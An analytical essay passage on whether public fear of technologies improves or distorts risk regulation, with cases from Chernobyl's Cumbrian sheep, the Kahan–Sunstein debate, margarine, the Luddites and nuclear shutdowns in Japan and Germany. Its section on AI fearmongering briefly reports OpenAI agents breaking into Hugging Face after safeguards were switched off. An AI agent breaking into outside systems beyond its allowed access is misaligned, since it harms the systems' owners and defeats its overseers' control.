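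Roeser accepts that emotions can mislead but suggests that other emotions can correct them. Someone afraid of a nuclear plant might, for instance, feel sympathy for the people breathing smoke from the coal plant it would replace. They never consented to the smoke either, but few people feel indignant about a danger they grew up with. Emotions alert people to unfairness more readily in new technologies than in old ones, which is a bias even if each perception is correct.

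If residents object because nobody asked them, giving them more safety statistics won't resolve their objection. The company would have to ask them, compensate them or let them refuse.

### What the sheep farmers knew

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, rain washed radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. British officials at first expected no significant effects. In June the government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep in the area and said the restrictions would last three weeks. The contamination did not fall as predicted, so the government extended the restrictions indefinitely, and lifted the last of them in 2012.

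The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers, and his paper *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992) describes what had gone wrong. The scientists had relied on research into clay soils, where caesium sticks to the clay and plants can't absorb it, but the Cumbrian hills have acidic, peaty soils, where plants can still take it up. The grass absorbed the caesium, the sheep ate the grass, and their droppings returned it to the soil.

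The farmers had not worked out this chemistry, but they knew hill farming. Officials advised them to keep their lambs in the valleys, where the grass was less contaminated, but the farmers knew this would use up grass they needed later. Scientists also fenced sheep into small plots to test whether spreading bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would help. The farmers warned that sheep used to open hillsides would do badly in pens, which would spoil the results. The scientists later abandoned the experiment without acknowledging the warning.

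Many farmers suspected that some of the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear complex, the site of a serious fire in 1957. Officials insisted that it came from Chernobyl. Scientists later attributed only about half of it to Chernobyl and the rest to other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

Wynne's study is a persuasive argument for consulting people with relevant experience, but weaker evidence that public fear contains hidden knowledge. The farmers were losing income and were angry about the restrictions themselves, so many of them wanted less protection from radiation. Somebody in London who is uneasy about nuclear power has no experience comparable to 30 years of working with sheep. But people who can't check the physics can still keep track of official promises. They can notice that restrictions forecast to last "three weeks" lasted 26 years, and reasonably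 trust the next forecast less.

In *Resistance to New Technology* (1995), a volume he edited on nuclear power, information technology and biotechnology, the social psychologist Martin Bauer argues more generally that public resistance works like pain. Pain makes people notice an injury, stop what they are doing and change it. Similarly, protest can show developers where a project is going wrong while they still have time to redesign it. Developers who see protest only as an obstacle lose this information.

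The comparison between protest and pain is good partly because pain is unreliable. Some pains have no injury behind them, and some cancers grow painlessly. The value of a protest as evidence of danger depends on how often people also protest against harmless things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 new technologies are seriously harmful, and that people resist 16 of those 20 but also 32 of the 80 harmless ones. Then 16 of the 48 technologies that meet resistance are harmful, or one in three, compared with 4 of the 52 that don't, or about 8%.

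In this example, resistance raises the chance that a technology is harmful from 20% to 33%. That is a good reason to investigate the technology but not to ban it automatically, since two-thirds of the banned technologies would be harmless. If people resisted harmful and harmless technologies equally often, their resistance would not help identify the harmful ones. Nobody has reliable figures for these rates. If resistance leads developers to make a technology safer, that technology may later be counted as harmless.

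### Values or blunders?

If public fear is an unreliable guide to danger, officials have no reason to do what the public wants, unless the public is entitled to decide for some other reason. Sunstein and four reviewers of his book *Laws of Fear* debated this issue in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2006. Kahan and colleagues open their review with a difficulty for their own side, which is that most citizens lack the technical information needed to judge a risk, as well as the inclination and ability to make sense of it. They ask why the law should then give citizens' opinions any weight against those of experts.

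Their answer relies on what they call "cultural cognition", the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of one's group. They classify values on two scales, one from hierarchy to equality and the other from individualism to solidarity. An egalitarian who blames industry for inequality will readily accept evidence that factories are dangerous, while an individualist who admires enterprise will find the same evidence weak.

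This theory explains why fears come in clusters, which is hard to explain if people are just bad at judging probabilities. In a 2016 Pew survey, 79% of liberal Democrats but 15% of conservative Republicans agreed that human activity is warming the planet. Americans who doubt this also tend to think nuclear power is safe. If one group were simply worse at understanding risk, it should disagree with scientists about both, but conservatives are closer than liberals to most scientists' view on nuclear power.

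Being good at reasoning may not help. In an experiment that Kahan and others published in 2017, participants saw results from an invented skin cream trial. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream seems to do harm, because 75% of its users improved compared with 84% of the others, even though more users improved in total. Fewer than half the participants got this right, and people who were good with numbers did better.

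Other participants saw similar figures about gun control and crime. Among them, people who were good with numbers did well mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results on whether numerical skill makes this bias worse.

Even if experts are right about the size of a risk, they still have to judge how much it matters. In *The Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein*, a blog post about the review, Kahan (2005) accepts that scientists may know more than the public about the size of a risk, but denies that they have any "special competence" to say what vision of society the law should express.

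Cost-benefit analysis includes value judgments. Analysts often infer the value of preventing a death from wages. If workers demand an extra $1,000 a year for a job that raises their yearly chance of death by 1 in 10,000, analysts divide the extra pay by the extra risk and get $10 million per death. Using the same figure for people who live beside a reactor assumes that an imposed risk is no worse than a chosen one. A resident can reject that assumption without making a factual error.

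Kahan and colleagues concede that Sunstein's case for experts has some merit. If disputes about risk are disputes about how to live, settling them openly could let the winners use the law to humiliate the losers. Kahan's examples are people who want strict drug laws to mark drug users as deviant and people who want strict gun laws because they hate what guns stand for. A liberal state isn't supposed to take sides in this way. Talk of costs and benefits may keep the peace by hiding what the argument is about. Kahan says he is "very uncertain and ambivalent" about whether public debate could do better.

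In his reply, Sunstein accepts that cultural groups fear different things, but he argues that this is a product of bounded rationality (the limits of ordinary human reasoning), not an alternative to it. People pick up beliefs from those around them and let their moral and political commitments affect their judgement of the facts. Someone who overestimates the deaths from nuclear power because her friends do, and because she dislikes large companies, is still wrong about the number. Sunstein argues that democratic governments should respond to people's values but not to their "blunders". On this view, a government can ignore a factual error without being undemocratic, even if the error has deep cultural roots.

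Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that cultural worldviews affect experts' judgements too, and that a genuine commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing the public's. They still denied that ordinary biases explain cultural cognition. But they said that beliefs formed this way should guide the law only "sometimes", and that they had "overstated" their position if they had seemed to say democracy must respect every culturally grounded belief, however mistaken.

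With these concessions, both sides agree that values should count and that a plain factual error should not decide policy. The remaining dispute is about how to tell whether a real person's fear reflects values or error, and who should make that judgment.

One way to tell objections based on mistaken facts from those based on values is to ask what a person would want if she believed the correct facts. Suppose a woman opposes a waste site because she thinks it will give her children cancer. If she drops her opposition on learning that it won't, her objection was factual. If she still objects because richer towns refused the site, she has a complaint about fairness that officials ought to hear. But some objections that survive the correct facts don't deserve deference, such as that of someone who knows a factory is poisoning its neighbours and still opposes regulating it because he dislikes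 regulators.

Officials can't run this test alone, because they may know the facts but don't know what people would want after accepting them. They have to give some citizens the evidence and time to think about it, and then ask. This favours Kahan's side. But *Risk regulation* (2006), a post on a legal blog, judged the review better as a critique than as a plan for institutions, because its suggestions for them were vague. Sunstein has a workable institution but no good way of noticing when its assumptions conflict with what people value, while his critics can notice such conflicts but lack a workable institution.

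Cultural cognition also explains why groups differ in what they fear, but not why some fears are common in all of them. In the United States, worries about genetically modified food and mobile phone radiation don't follow cultural lines, and people who know more science are more likely to agree with scientists about these risks. Sunstein's explanation fits those cases better.

It is also somewhat uncertain whether worldviews cause fears. In the discussion below his post, Kahan said he was fairly confident that worldviews shape fears and not the reverse, mainly because it is hard to see why fearing nuclear power would make someone want a more equal distribution of wealth. That is reasonable, but people might also get both the worldview and the fear from their upbringing or from political leaders.

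### When the response is the danger

Experts can also propose remedies that are worse than the risk. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp criticise researchers who study human extinction for neglecting this "response risk", the danger that measures against a catastrophe will themselves do harm. Climate scientists already include it in their assessments. For instance, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the planet, but if a war destroyed the spraying system, the warming it had held back would return very quickly.

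Cremer and Kemp worry especially about emergency powers. The United States adopted the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance and detention, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The threat of sudden nuclear war served to justify giving the president sole power to launch nuclear weapons. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the severity of the disaster. That correlation is suggestive, but governments may also use more emergency powers because they are handling a disaster badly.

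If the threat is human extinction, almost any measure can seem justified. Cremer and Kemp point to a 2019 paper in which Bostrom considered how to stop individuals from making weapons of mass destruction. He described a worldwide surveillance system in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Cremer and Kemp fear that autocrats could exploit such proposals. Bostrom has since warned that enforcing a pause in AI might lead to totalitarianism, which is also a response risk, so he now shares at least part of their concern.

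They propose putting such recommendations before assemblies of ordinary citizens, because these citizens will bear the risk. They also claim that democracies judge better, citing mathematical work showing that a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of individually better ones who think alike.

A majority can be much more reliable than its individual members, or much less. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and they err independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all rely on the same news report and so go wrong together, the majority will be right only 60% of the time. If they err independently but each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. An availability cascade, in which people adopt a fear from one another, destroys the independence that makes large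 groups wise. An assembly helps only if its members hear varied evidence and think for themselves.

The other part of the argument is that voters restrain extreme plans. Cremer and Kemp doubt that ordinary citizens would agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a glorious future in space, and they are surely right. They cite surveys showing little support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change as evidence that the public takes catastrophe seriously. They even mention the common complaint that citizens are too cautious about genetically modified organisms and nuclear power.

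That last piece of evidence shows that the public is cautious, but not that it is cautious about the right things. Voters also have less reason to worry about dangers to foreigners or to people not yet born.

A bigger problem is that fear can weaken the public's restraint on governments. Cremer and Kemp themselves observe that greater fear makes strong emergency powers easier to justify. They reply that, according to disaster research, mass panic is largely a myth, while panic among leaders is a real danger. But that research mostly covers behaviour during floods and earthquakes. People who calmly help their neighbours in a flood might still vote for mass surveillance a month after a terrorist attack. Citizens' assemblies are therefore a more promising check than raw public opinion, since their members have time to consider the downsides of the proposed protection.

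### Disasters that didn't happen

When a check on a dangerous project works, no disaster follows, so people may conclude that the danger was never real. This is the "preparedness paradox". Jonas, quoted in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, says that people prophesy doom to prevent it. He calls it "the height of injustice" to mock the alarmists later because things did not turn out so badly.

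The year-2000 computer problem, over which Pinker and Torres disagree, is the standard example. Suppose that in 1998 someone thought there was a 50% chance that unrepaired computers would cause major disruption, and that repairs would have a 90% chance of preventing it. A quiet New Year was then certain if the danger was imaginary and 90% likely if it was real, so seeing one should lower the person's estimate that the danger was real only from 50% to about 47%. If nobody had repaired anything, a quiet New Year would have shown that the danger was imaginary.

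Further evidence comes from places where the precautions were missing or failed. In the last days of 1999, thousands of card machines in British shops stopped working because they could not handle dates in the new year. In 2000 a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong assessments of the risk of Down's syndrome. The fault was clearly real and could hurt people. But Pinker points out that those who did little had few problems, which suggests that many of the repairs could have waited. It made sense to repair the computers that run banks and power stations before the new year, and to leave many office machines until something went wrong.

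The episode is weak evidence about the value of public fear, because programmers found the problem and engineers fixed it. It does show why it is a mistake to judge any alarm only by whether the disaster came.

Anyone whose predicted catastrophe fails to arrive can also use the paradox as an excuse and say that the warning prevented it, so the claim needs evidence of what people did differently and how that stopped the harm. For the year-2000 problem, the evidence includes the faults that programmers found and corrected, and what happened to the computers that nobody repaired. Historians who ask whether dread of nuclear war helped to prevent it can't compare this world with one where people were unafraid. They have to trace what frightened people demanded, what governments did in response, and whether those measures made a war less likely.

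## The case that costs, interests and distrust matter more than fear

Anyone who claims that public fear made people safer, or less safe, has to show that frightened people's demands led the government to make a rule it would not otherwise have made. They also have to show that the rule changed what companies or citizens did, and that this change raised or lowered the total danger. Some writers think at least one of these steps is usually missing. They think apparent fear of a technology is often a symptom of some other grievance, or a pretext for protecting somebody's income.

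### Where the chain can break

Fear doesn't always lead people to demand change. The Americans who rated handguns the riskiest of 30 items in 2013 wanted almost no change to them. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that people's support for legal requirements on AI depended largely on whether they thought EU regulation was already adequate. Someone who fears AI but trusts the regulators may not ask for new requirements. However, people who feared uncontrollable AI also tended to think there was too little regulation, so fear may still affect support by shaping that judgement.

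Public demand for a rule doesn't always produce one. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares how the United States, Colombia and Australia consulted their citizens about AI, and its full title includes the claim that policymakers "are not really listening".

People can also get round a rule. When the US Congress banned yellow margarine because it looked too much like butter, companies sold white margarine and a colouring to turn it yellow.

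A rule may change behaviour without reducing the danger. In the 1950s American politicians restricted the contents of comic books, hoping to make teenagers less aggressive. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, points out that teenage aggression remained a major problem.

If each of these four steps happened half the time, fear would change the danger in only one case in 16. The real figure is probably higher, because a demand strong enough to produce a rule may also be strong enough to get it enforced. Fear can also change the danger without government action, for instance when shoppers refuse to buy a product.

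### Margarine and coffee

The best-known histories of this kind are by Calestous Juma, a Kenyan-born scholar of innovation at Harvard. In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), he argued that disputes over a technology's risks to health, morals or the environment often hide economic worries.

Margarine, a cheap French substitute for butter, is a good example because American dairy farmers stood to lose a lot of money from it. An 1886 pamphlet, *Oleomargarine and Butterine*, has one chapter arguing that margarine was "not wholesome" and others on the damage to the dairy interest and the falling price of butter. Congress taxed margarine that year. According to Technology Liberation Front's *Book Review* (2016), the dairy industry also got five states to require pink dye in imitation butter, which is hard to explain as a health measure. The industry later pressed the president of Iowa State College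 to suppress a pamphlet on margarine's safety.

The dairy industry tells the story differently. Dairy Business' *How the fight against "bogus butter" changed the world* credits the butter law with giving the federal government a role in regulating food, which later helped consumers. But an honest label would have been enough to protect shoppers' legitimate interest in knowing whether they were buying butter.

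People who stood to lose power or money resisted coffee. TWAS's *Innovation and Its Enemies* recounts that people in Yemen first drank it in mosques to stay awake, but coffee houses then replaced mosques as the main place to meet and exchange ideas. Religious leaders began to argue that coffee was intoxicating, like wine. A review of Juma's book reposted on the blog Minor Thoughts says bans on coffee were usually meant to stop this free exchange of ideas. Charles II of England tried to close the coffee houses explicitly because people disparaged their rulers there. Coffee spread despite this resistance, which in Europe also came from the makers of beer and wine.

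These stories of powerful groups exploiting fear don't show that fear is unimportant. A Cato Institute reviewer of Juma's *Innovation and Its Enemies* asks why so many people with nothing to lose, including some who would benefit, also oppose new technologies. If the dairy lobby needed a public ready to distrust an unfamiliar food, that distrust was part of the cause. Juma also chose technologies that had caused famous controversies, so his cases can't show how often interests are behind public fear.

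Juma himself gave psychology a large role. He told Spooner, in the interview *When people become innovation's greatest threats*, that people resist losing income, identity, worldview or power, and that they respond to perceived losses, whatever the evidence. In Africa, he said, early worries that mobile phones caused cancer faded as the benefits became obvious, but opposition to genetically engineered crops has lasted, partly because the crops seem to threaten existing ways of farming and partly because people feel shut out of developing them.

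### What the Luddites wanted

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines, mostly in 1811 and 1812. In the Midlands, their quarrel was about pay and working conditions, although people now use "Luddite" to mean someone who hates technology.

In *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, Griffin describes how Luddism began in early 1811. Knitters at Arnold, near Nottingham, removed wires from their employers' knitting frames and left them in churches as "hostages". They wanted fair prices for their work, properly apprenticed workers, and wages in cash instead of goods. When the employers refused, the knitters began breaking frames.

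The knitting frame had existed for more than 200 years. In November 1811, a group at Bulwell destroyed an employer's "wide" frames, which let him replace men with lower-paid women, but left the standard frames alone. The historian Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called this sort of wrecking "collective bargaining by riot". Earlier that year, in late March, a public meeting had resolved to restore the old rates of pay, which calmed the knitters for a while, although some attacks continued. If they had objected to the frames themselves, a promise of better pay would not have calmed them.

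Kevin Binfield, who edited the Luddites' writings, exaggerates when he says in Smithsonian magazine's *What the Luddites Really Fought Against* that they "were totally fine with machines". In Yorkshire and Lancashire, the Luddites mainly attacked shearing frames and power looms, which threatened to replace skilled workers. Hobsbawm accepts that hostility to such machines was real, but he thinks workers objected to unemployment and a lower standard of living, wherever the threat came from.

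The Luddites also show how little a popular demand can achieve. In 1809 Parliament repealed a law against hiring workers without apprenticeships in the woollen trades. A petition with a reported 130,000 signatures won no meaningful government support. Once the frame-breaking started, Parliament made it punishable by death.

The comparison with modern technologies is limited. The Luddites feared poverty, which a pay rise could relieve, but higher pay would not relieve people's fear of a reactor accident or an engineered virus.

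### When voters care more about something else

Political scientists disagree about how much public opinion affects policy in general. Burstein reviewed the published research and found a substantial effect, even after accounting for political organisations and elites, and a larger one on issues the public considered important. *Democracy's Denominator* looked at hundreds of issues on the American national agenda between 1947 and 2000 and found little or no relationship between public opinion and what the government did.

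Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers choose which issues to study. Pollsters mostly ask about prominent ones. For example, a government might decide 100 issues, of which pollsters ask about ten. It follows the majority on eight of those ten. On the other 90 it ignores the public but agrees with the majority half the time by chance. A researcher who starts from the polls will find that policy matches opinion 80% of the time, while one who starts from the full list will find a match 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

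If this is right, the public can usually get its way only on issues it ranks highly. In a discussion of education policy, The Loop's *Why does public opinion sometimes but not always affect policy making* calls public attention a necessary condition for opinion to matter. A person may tell a pollster she is very worried about a technology and then vote based on food prices. That leaves organised groups more room to influence policy. According to Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014), historians of American policy mention interest groups nearly as often as legislators and officials when they explain a change, and give public opinion a much smaller direct role. They also report high success rates for technology industries.

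Such histories probably understate the public's influence, because a politician who drops a plan for fear of the voters leaves historians little to write about. But the research gives reason not to treat a poll that finds widespread worry as evidence that a ban is coming. An accident can change this quickly by moving a technology from the bottom of voters' concerns to the top.

### Technology panics

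The psychologist Amy Orben has described how worry about a technology can produce much activity but very little policy. She calls this pattern a "Sisyphean cycle", after the Greek king condemned to roll a boulder uphill forever.

The cycle begins when a new technology becomes popular and people blame it for a social problem, usually one involving children. In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. Politicians then win favourable headlines by promising to act, but leave scientists to find a solution. The scientists have no general theory, so they ask the same questions about addiction and violence that others asked about the last technology. Before they have useful answers, a newer technology arrives and people start worrying about that instead.

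Some people have used the idea of technology panics to dismiss parents' worries as silly. ITIF's *Technology Panic Attacks, From Radio to Social Media, With Amy Orben* (2020), a podcast from an American technology think tank, compares a documentary critical of social media companies to "generations of fear mongers" who blamed books and bicycles. The magazine Future presented Orben's theory as explaining why people had "misunderstood" the effects of technology on the young. Critics object that the word "panic" is convenient for companies because it shifts attention from complaints about their products to the state of mind of the people complaining.

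Orben's theory is less favorable to companies than this suggests. She also argued that by the time the evidence is good enough, a technology may be so entrenched that controlling it is slow and expensive. In later work described by the University of Cambridge, she and a colleague warned that research on digital harms moves too slowly for governments to hold technology companies to account. If they are right, the weak response to past worries is a problem even if most of those worries were mistaken. Her examples are also mostly children's entertainment, so they provide little evidence about technologies that could kill millions of people.

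### Does the AI industry spread fear?

Critics of AI companies also make the opposite charge, that the industry encourages fear. This charge became common in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Marx (2026) replied in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that such stories generate press coverage and impress investors. Lennard (2026) complained in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that they draw attention away from data centres and AI weapons.

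The British science writer Philip Ball developed the argument that October in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He says the industry has set the terms of debate by promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that reporters then treat anyone inside a company as an authority on the end of the world. He had argued in September that this language also hides who is responsible. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, many reports said they had "gone rogue", but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the agents a route to the internet.

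The machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan dismissed AI companies' calls for regulation as "theater" when Cerf (2026) asked him about them in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. He thinks companies preparing to sell shares to the public want to be able to excuse a missed financial target by saying they were busy saving humanity.

Ball (2026) himself concedes, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, that many of the people who warn of AI catastrophe believe what they say, and that Coxon left because he was truly worried. He also notes that the warnings are old. Bostrom published a book about the danger in 2014. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a global ban, have no AI model to sell. Such warnings are also a risky way to advertise, since a customer or a legislator might take them literally. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out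 Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* does so in its title.

A company's motive for giving a warning doesn't settle whether the warning is true. If a company would say the same thing whether or not the danger was real, its statement is weak evidence, and people should look at the arguments and at researchers who have nothing to gain. Jordan does this to some extent. He exempts Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who now works directly on safety, from his criticism. When Cerf asked whether the Hugging Face affair was "fear marketing" or showed something new about the models, Jordan answered "Both". Mitchell's point also fits the worriers' view fairly well, because a company accidentally leaving a security gap is one of the things they worry about.

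Critics accuse the industry of playing down dangers to protect sales and of talking them up to attract investors. Together, these charges risk making the industry guilty whatever it does. A theory based on commercial interests is testable only if it predicts which fears a company will encourage. One plausible version is that companies will talk about distant dangers that make their products sound powerful, and resist costly rules on present harms. A company that lobbied for strict, expensive limits on its own most advanced models would be evidence against this.

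### Telling the explanations apart

If interests matter more than fear, there should be cases in which many people were afraid and policy hardly changed. British worry about teenagers' screen time looks like one, at least up to 2020. Orben describes a health secretary who regularly talked about standing up to social media companies and got good press for it, but achieved relatively little. However, someone who thinks fear is powerful can answer that voters didn't rank the issue highly enough.

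If interests matter more than fear, policy should also sometimes change when public fear does not. The end of the American margarine tax is a fairly good example. The US House of Representatives' *Tax Reform with a Side of Margarine* explains that margarine grew more popular during the Depression and the Second World War, but the tax stayed. Support for it weakened when manufacturers began using more American farm crops, including soybeans, and Midwestern politicians found that they represented farmers on both sides. During the House debate, a California congressman said that both sides had called it "definitely an economic fight". Congress repealed the tax in 1950.

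Margarine shows only that interests can change policy without much help from fear. A better test is to find a moment when fear rose suddenly and the interests stayed roughly the same. If the rules tightened soon afterwards, fear probably had something to do with it. A reactor accident provides such a moment, because it can frighten a whole country overnight without changing the power companies' political connections. But high construction costs can stop a reactor without any public opposition, and those costs may be high partly because of rules the public demanded out of fear.

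## Nuclear power and nuclear weapons: what fear cost and what it may have prevented

Three accidents at nuclear power stations frightened people far beyond the places where they happened: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. Public fear rose within days of each accident. Economists have used the two larger accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, to estimate how many people died because countries then closed reactors or stopped building them. Fear of nuclear weapons may have saved lives by helping to end most open-air tests and discouraging governments from using the bomb.

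### Who made use of Chernobyl

*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) compares growth in the number of nuclear plants across countries before and after Chernobyl. Growth fell immediately after the accident and did not recover. The decline was mainly in democracies, which had most of the plants.

They then looked for signs that rival industries had exploited the fear. In the United States, fossil fuel companies gave more money to congressional candidates after the accident. Members of Congress who received more of this money voted against nuclear power more often, a pattern that did not exist before 1986. Newspapers with more fossil fuel advertising began to publish more anti-nuclear articles than other newspapers. In Britain, members of parliament officially sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. They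 were no more likely than their colleagues to raise other public safety issues, so a general concern for safety does not explain the change well.

Public fear and the miners' interests seem to have combined here. The miners already had a reason to dislike nuclear power, because Margaret Thatcher's government saw it as a way to depend less on them. After the accident, they had an argument that frightened voters would listen to. The study can't show how much effect fear or the miners' interests would have had alone.

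Its estimate of the years of life lost is much weaker. Makarin and colleagues used satellite measurements from 2000 to 2020 to estimate how much nuclear plants reduce air pollution, and then calculated how much the extra pollution shortened lives. Their total is 318 million years of life lost worldwide since 1986, including 141 million in the United States. The US figure works out to five months for each of about 340 million Americans, which is a lot for a country whose air was becoming much cleaner for other reasons. They warn in the draft that the worldwide figure "should not be interpreted literally", and they do not subtract the harm from accidents that might have happened at the reactors that were never built.

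The estimate also depends on how many reactors companies would have built without Chernobyl. In the United States the boom had ended years earlier. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and then ordered no more for about 30 years.

The Chernobyl accident led engineers to study and upgrade all reactors of the same type, and the International Atomic Energy Agency to tighten its safety rules. But it also led democracies to build so few new plants that they kept old ones running past their planned retirement dates, and Makarin and colleagues found that such plants are more likely to have accidents.

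### Were reactors just too expensive?

Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* treats the accident as only one of the industry's troubles. The most obvious other one is cost. The estimate for two new reactors in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, and they eventually cost more than $30 billion. In 2017 two utilities in South Carolina abandoned a similar, half-built pair. A gas plant, by contrast, takes about two years to build.

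In a 2020 paper in Joule, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues used five decades of American construction data to show that later plants of a given reactor design cost more than the first, when experience should have made them cheaper. "Soft" costs such as supervising workers made up more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. The researchers attributed roughly a third of that increase to engineering changes, some made for safety and some for other reasons, and most of the rest to less productive work. Productivity at recent sites was as little as one-thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

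Safety rules therefore directly explain at most a third of the increase. They may explain more indirectly, because a crew also counts as unproductive when it waits for an inspector or rebuilds a wall after a rule changes. American regulators did sometimes add requirements during construction.

Local opposition may also have raised construction costs. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) reports that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with more pro-environmental politics, while coal plants did not. High local wages alone would not explain this difference, because they would have made coal plants more expensive too. However, the paper calls the evidence only suggestive, and a shortage of specialised workers might also explain the difference if it affected nuclear plants more than coal plants. Without local fear, the industry would probably have built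 somewhat cheaper reactors, but it would still have had serious problems managing construction.

### Cold homes in Japan

The case that fear killed people is stronger where a country shut down working reactors. Within 14 months of the Fukushima accident, all of Japan's reactors had stopped. Nuclear power had supplied over 30% of the country's electricity, and imported fossil fuels replaced most of it.

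Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, examined how the shutdown affected household electricity prices. Prices mostly rose more in regions that had relied heavily on nuclear power. Between January 2011 and December 2014 the price rose by 38% in the Tokyo region and by 15% in Chugoku, in the west, where nuclear power had supplied 3% of the electricity. Because the regions' dependence on nuclear power was settled before the accident, the researchers could treat the differences between regions as something like an experiment.

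They then estimated how people responded to higher prices. A 10% price rise reduced electricity use by about 3%, so the rise in Tokyo would have cut it by about 9%. The cuts were larger in winter, when most Japanese homes use electricity for heating. Finally, they compared deaths in cold and mild weather. A single day below freezing raised the death rate by nearly 0.7%, and cold weather became deadlier as electricity prices rose.

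Neidell and colleagues calculate that higher electricity prices after the Fukushima accident killed at least 1,280 people in 21 large Japanese cities from 2011 to 2014. Those cities contain 28% of Japan's population, and scaling up gives more than 4,500 deaths nationally. They compare this with a projection of 130 deaths from the accident's radiation.

Each step in the chain is plausible, but the national total is rough. People in small towns may heat their homes differently from people in Tokyo. The electricity data came from spending by households with at least two members, which leaves out old people living alone, who may be at particular risk from cold. Oil prices were also high in 2012 and affected some regions more than others. On the other hand, the total omits anyone who died from the smoke from burning additional fossil fuels.

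Deaths from the shutdown should be compared with the deaths it could have prevented in future accidents, rather than with radiation deaths from the accident that had already happened. In the 2019 version, Neidell and colleagues wrote that ending nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident itself, but turning off the other reactors could only prevent another accident. If the shutdown caused about 1,100 deaths a year, and another accident would have killed around 1,360 people (counting both radiation and evacuation), the shutdown had to prevent an accident about every 15 months to prevent as many deaths as it caused. Even people who distrusted the Japanese nuclear industry would hardly have expected accidents that often.

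A much worse accident would change the calculation. During the crisis, Japanese officials privately considered a scenario in which people as far away as Tokyo might have to leave. A few months of inspections made sense after an earthquake and tsunami had overwhelmed one plant's defences, but keeping nearly all the reactors shut for years is harder to justify. Even with the reactors off, the government could have prevented some of the deaths by helping people pay for heating.

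### Coal smoke in Germany

Germany closed almost half of its reactors soon after Fukushima and decided to close the rest by 2022. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. They used hourly records of power plant operations and machine learning to estimate which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

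People often quote an older, higher figure from the 2019 version of the study, in which Jarvis and colleagues put the cost at about $12 billion a year, then more than €10 billion. They also estimated 1,100 excess deaths a year, a figure quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). The whole published range is lower, but the conclusion is still that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to find that the phase-out saved more than it cost.

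A rough calculation supports them. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with two accidents at the top of the international severity scale, or one per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, ten German reactors would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an accident each year. To justify a phase-out costing €3 billion to €8 billion a year, the accident would have to do €3 trillion to €8 trillion of damage. Germany's entire economy produces a little over €4 trillion a year. Someone could still defend the phase-out by arguing that the risk is higher than the record suggests, or that an imposed danger of losing a region for decades deserves extra weight, though that extra weight would have to be large.

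Fukushima was only one cause of the closures. In 2000, a German coalition government that included the anti-nuclear Green Party had agreed on a phase-out. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010 and reversed that decision a few months later, after the accident. The fear therefore revived an earlier plan that had the support of a large political movement. Germany could also have closed its coal plants first, which would have avoided much of the harm in the study.

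### Fleeing from radiation

Evacuating people to protect them from radiation can also kill them. According to *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, the evacuation around Fukushima killed an estimated 1,232 people, more than nine times the 130 deaths that scientists project from radiation. Many of the dead were old or ill. A 2012 report in The Lancet by Koichi Tanigawa and colleagues describes how officials moved patients out of hospitals and nursing homes, some without medical care. More than 50 patients died during the move or soon afterwards.

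Some people may still have been right to leave. The projection of 130 deaths already accounts for the evacuation, and it would have been higher if people had stayed. Officials also didn't know, when they ordered the evacuation, whether the damaged reactors would get worse. But for frail hospital patients, a long bus journey was much more dangerous than a few days of radiation, and a plan made in advance could have treated them differently. Some of the deaths came later, from the strain of living away from home for years. Letting people return earlier to the less contaminated areas might have prevented some of those.

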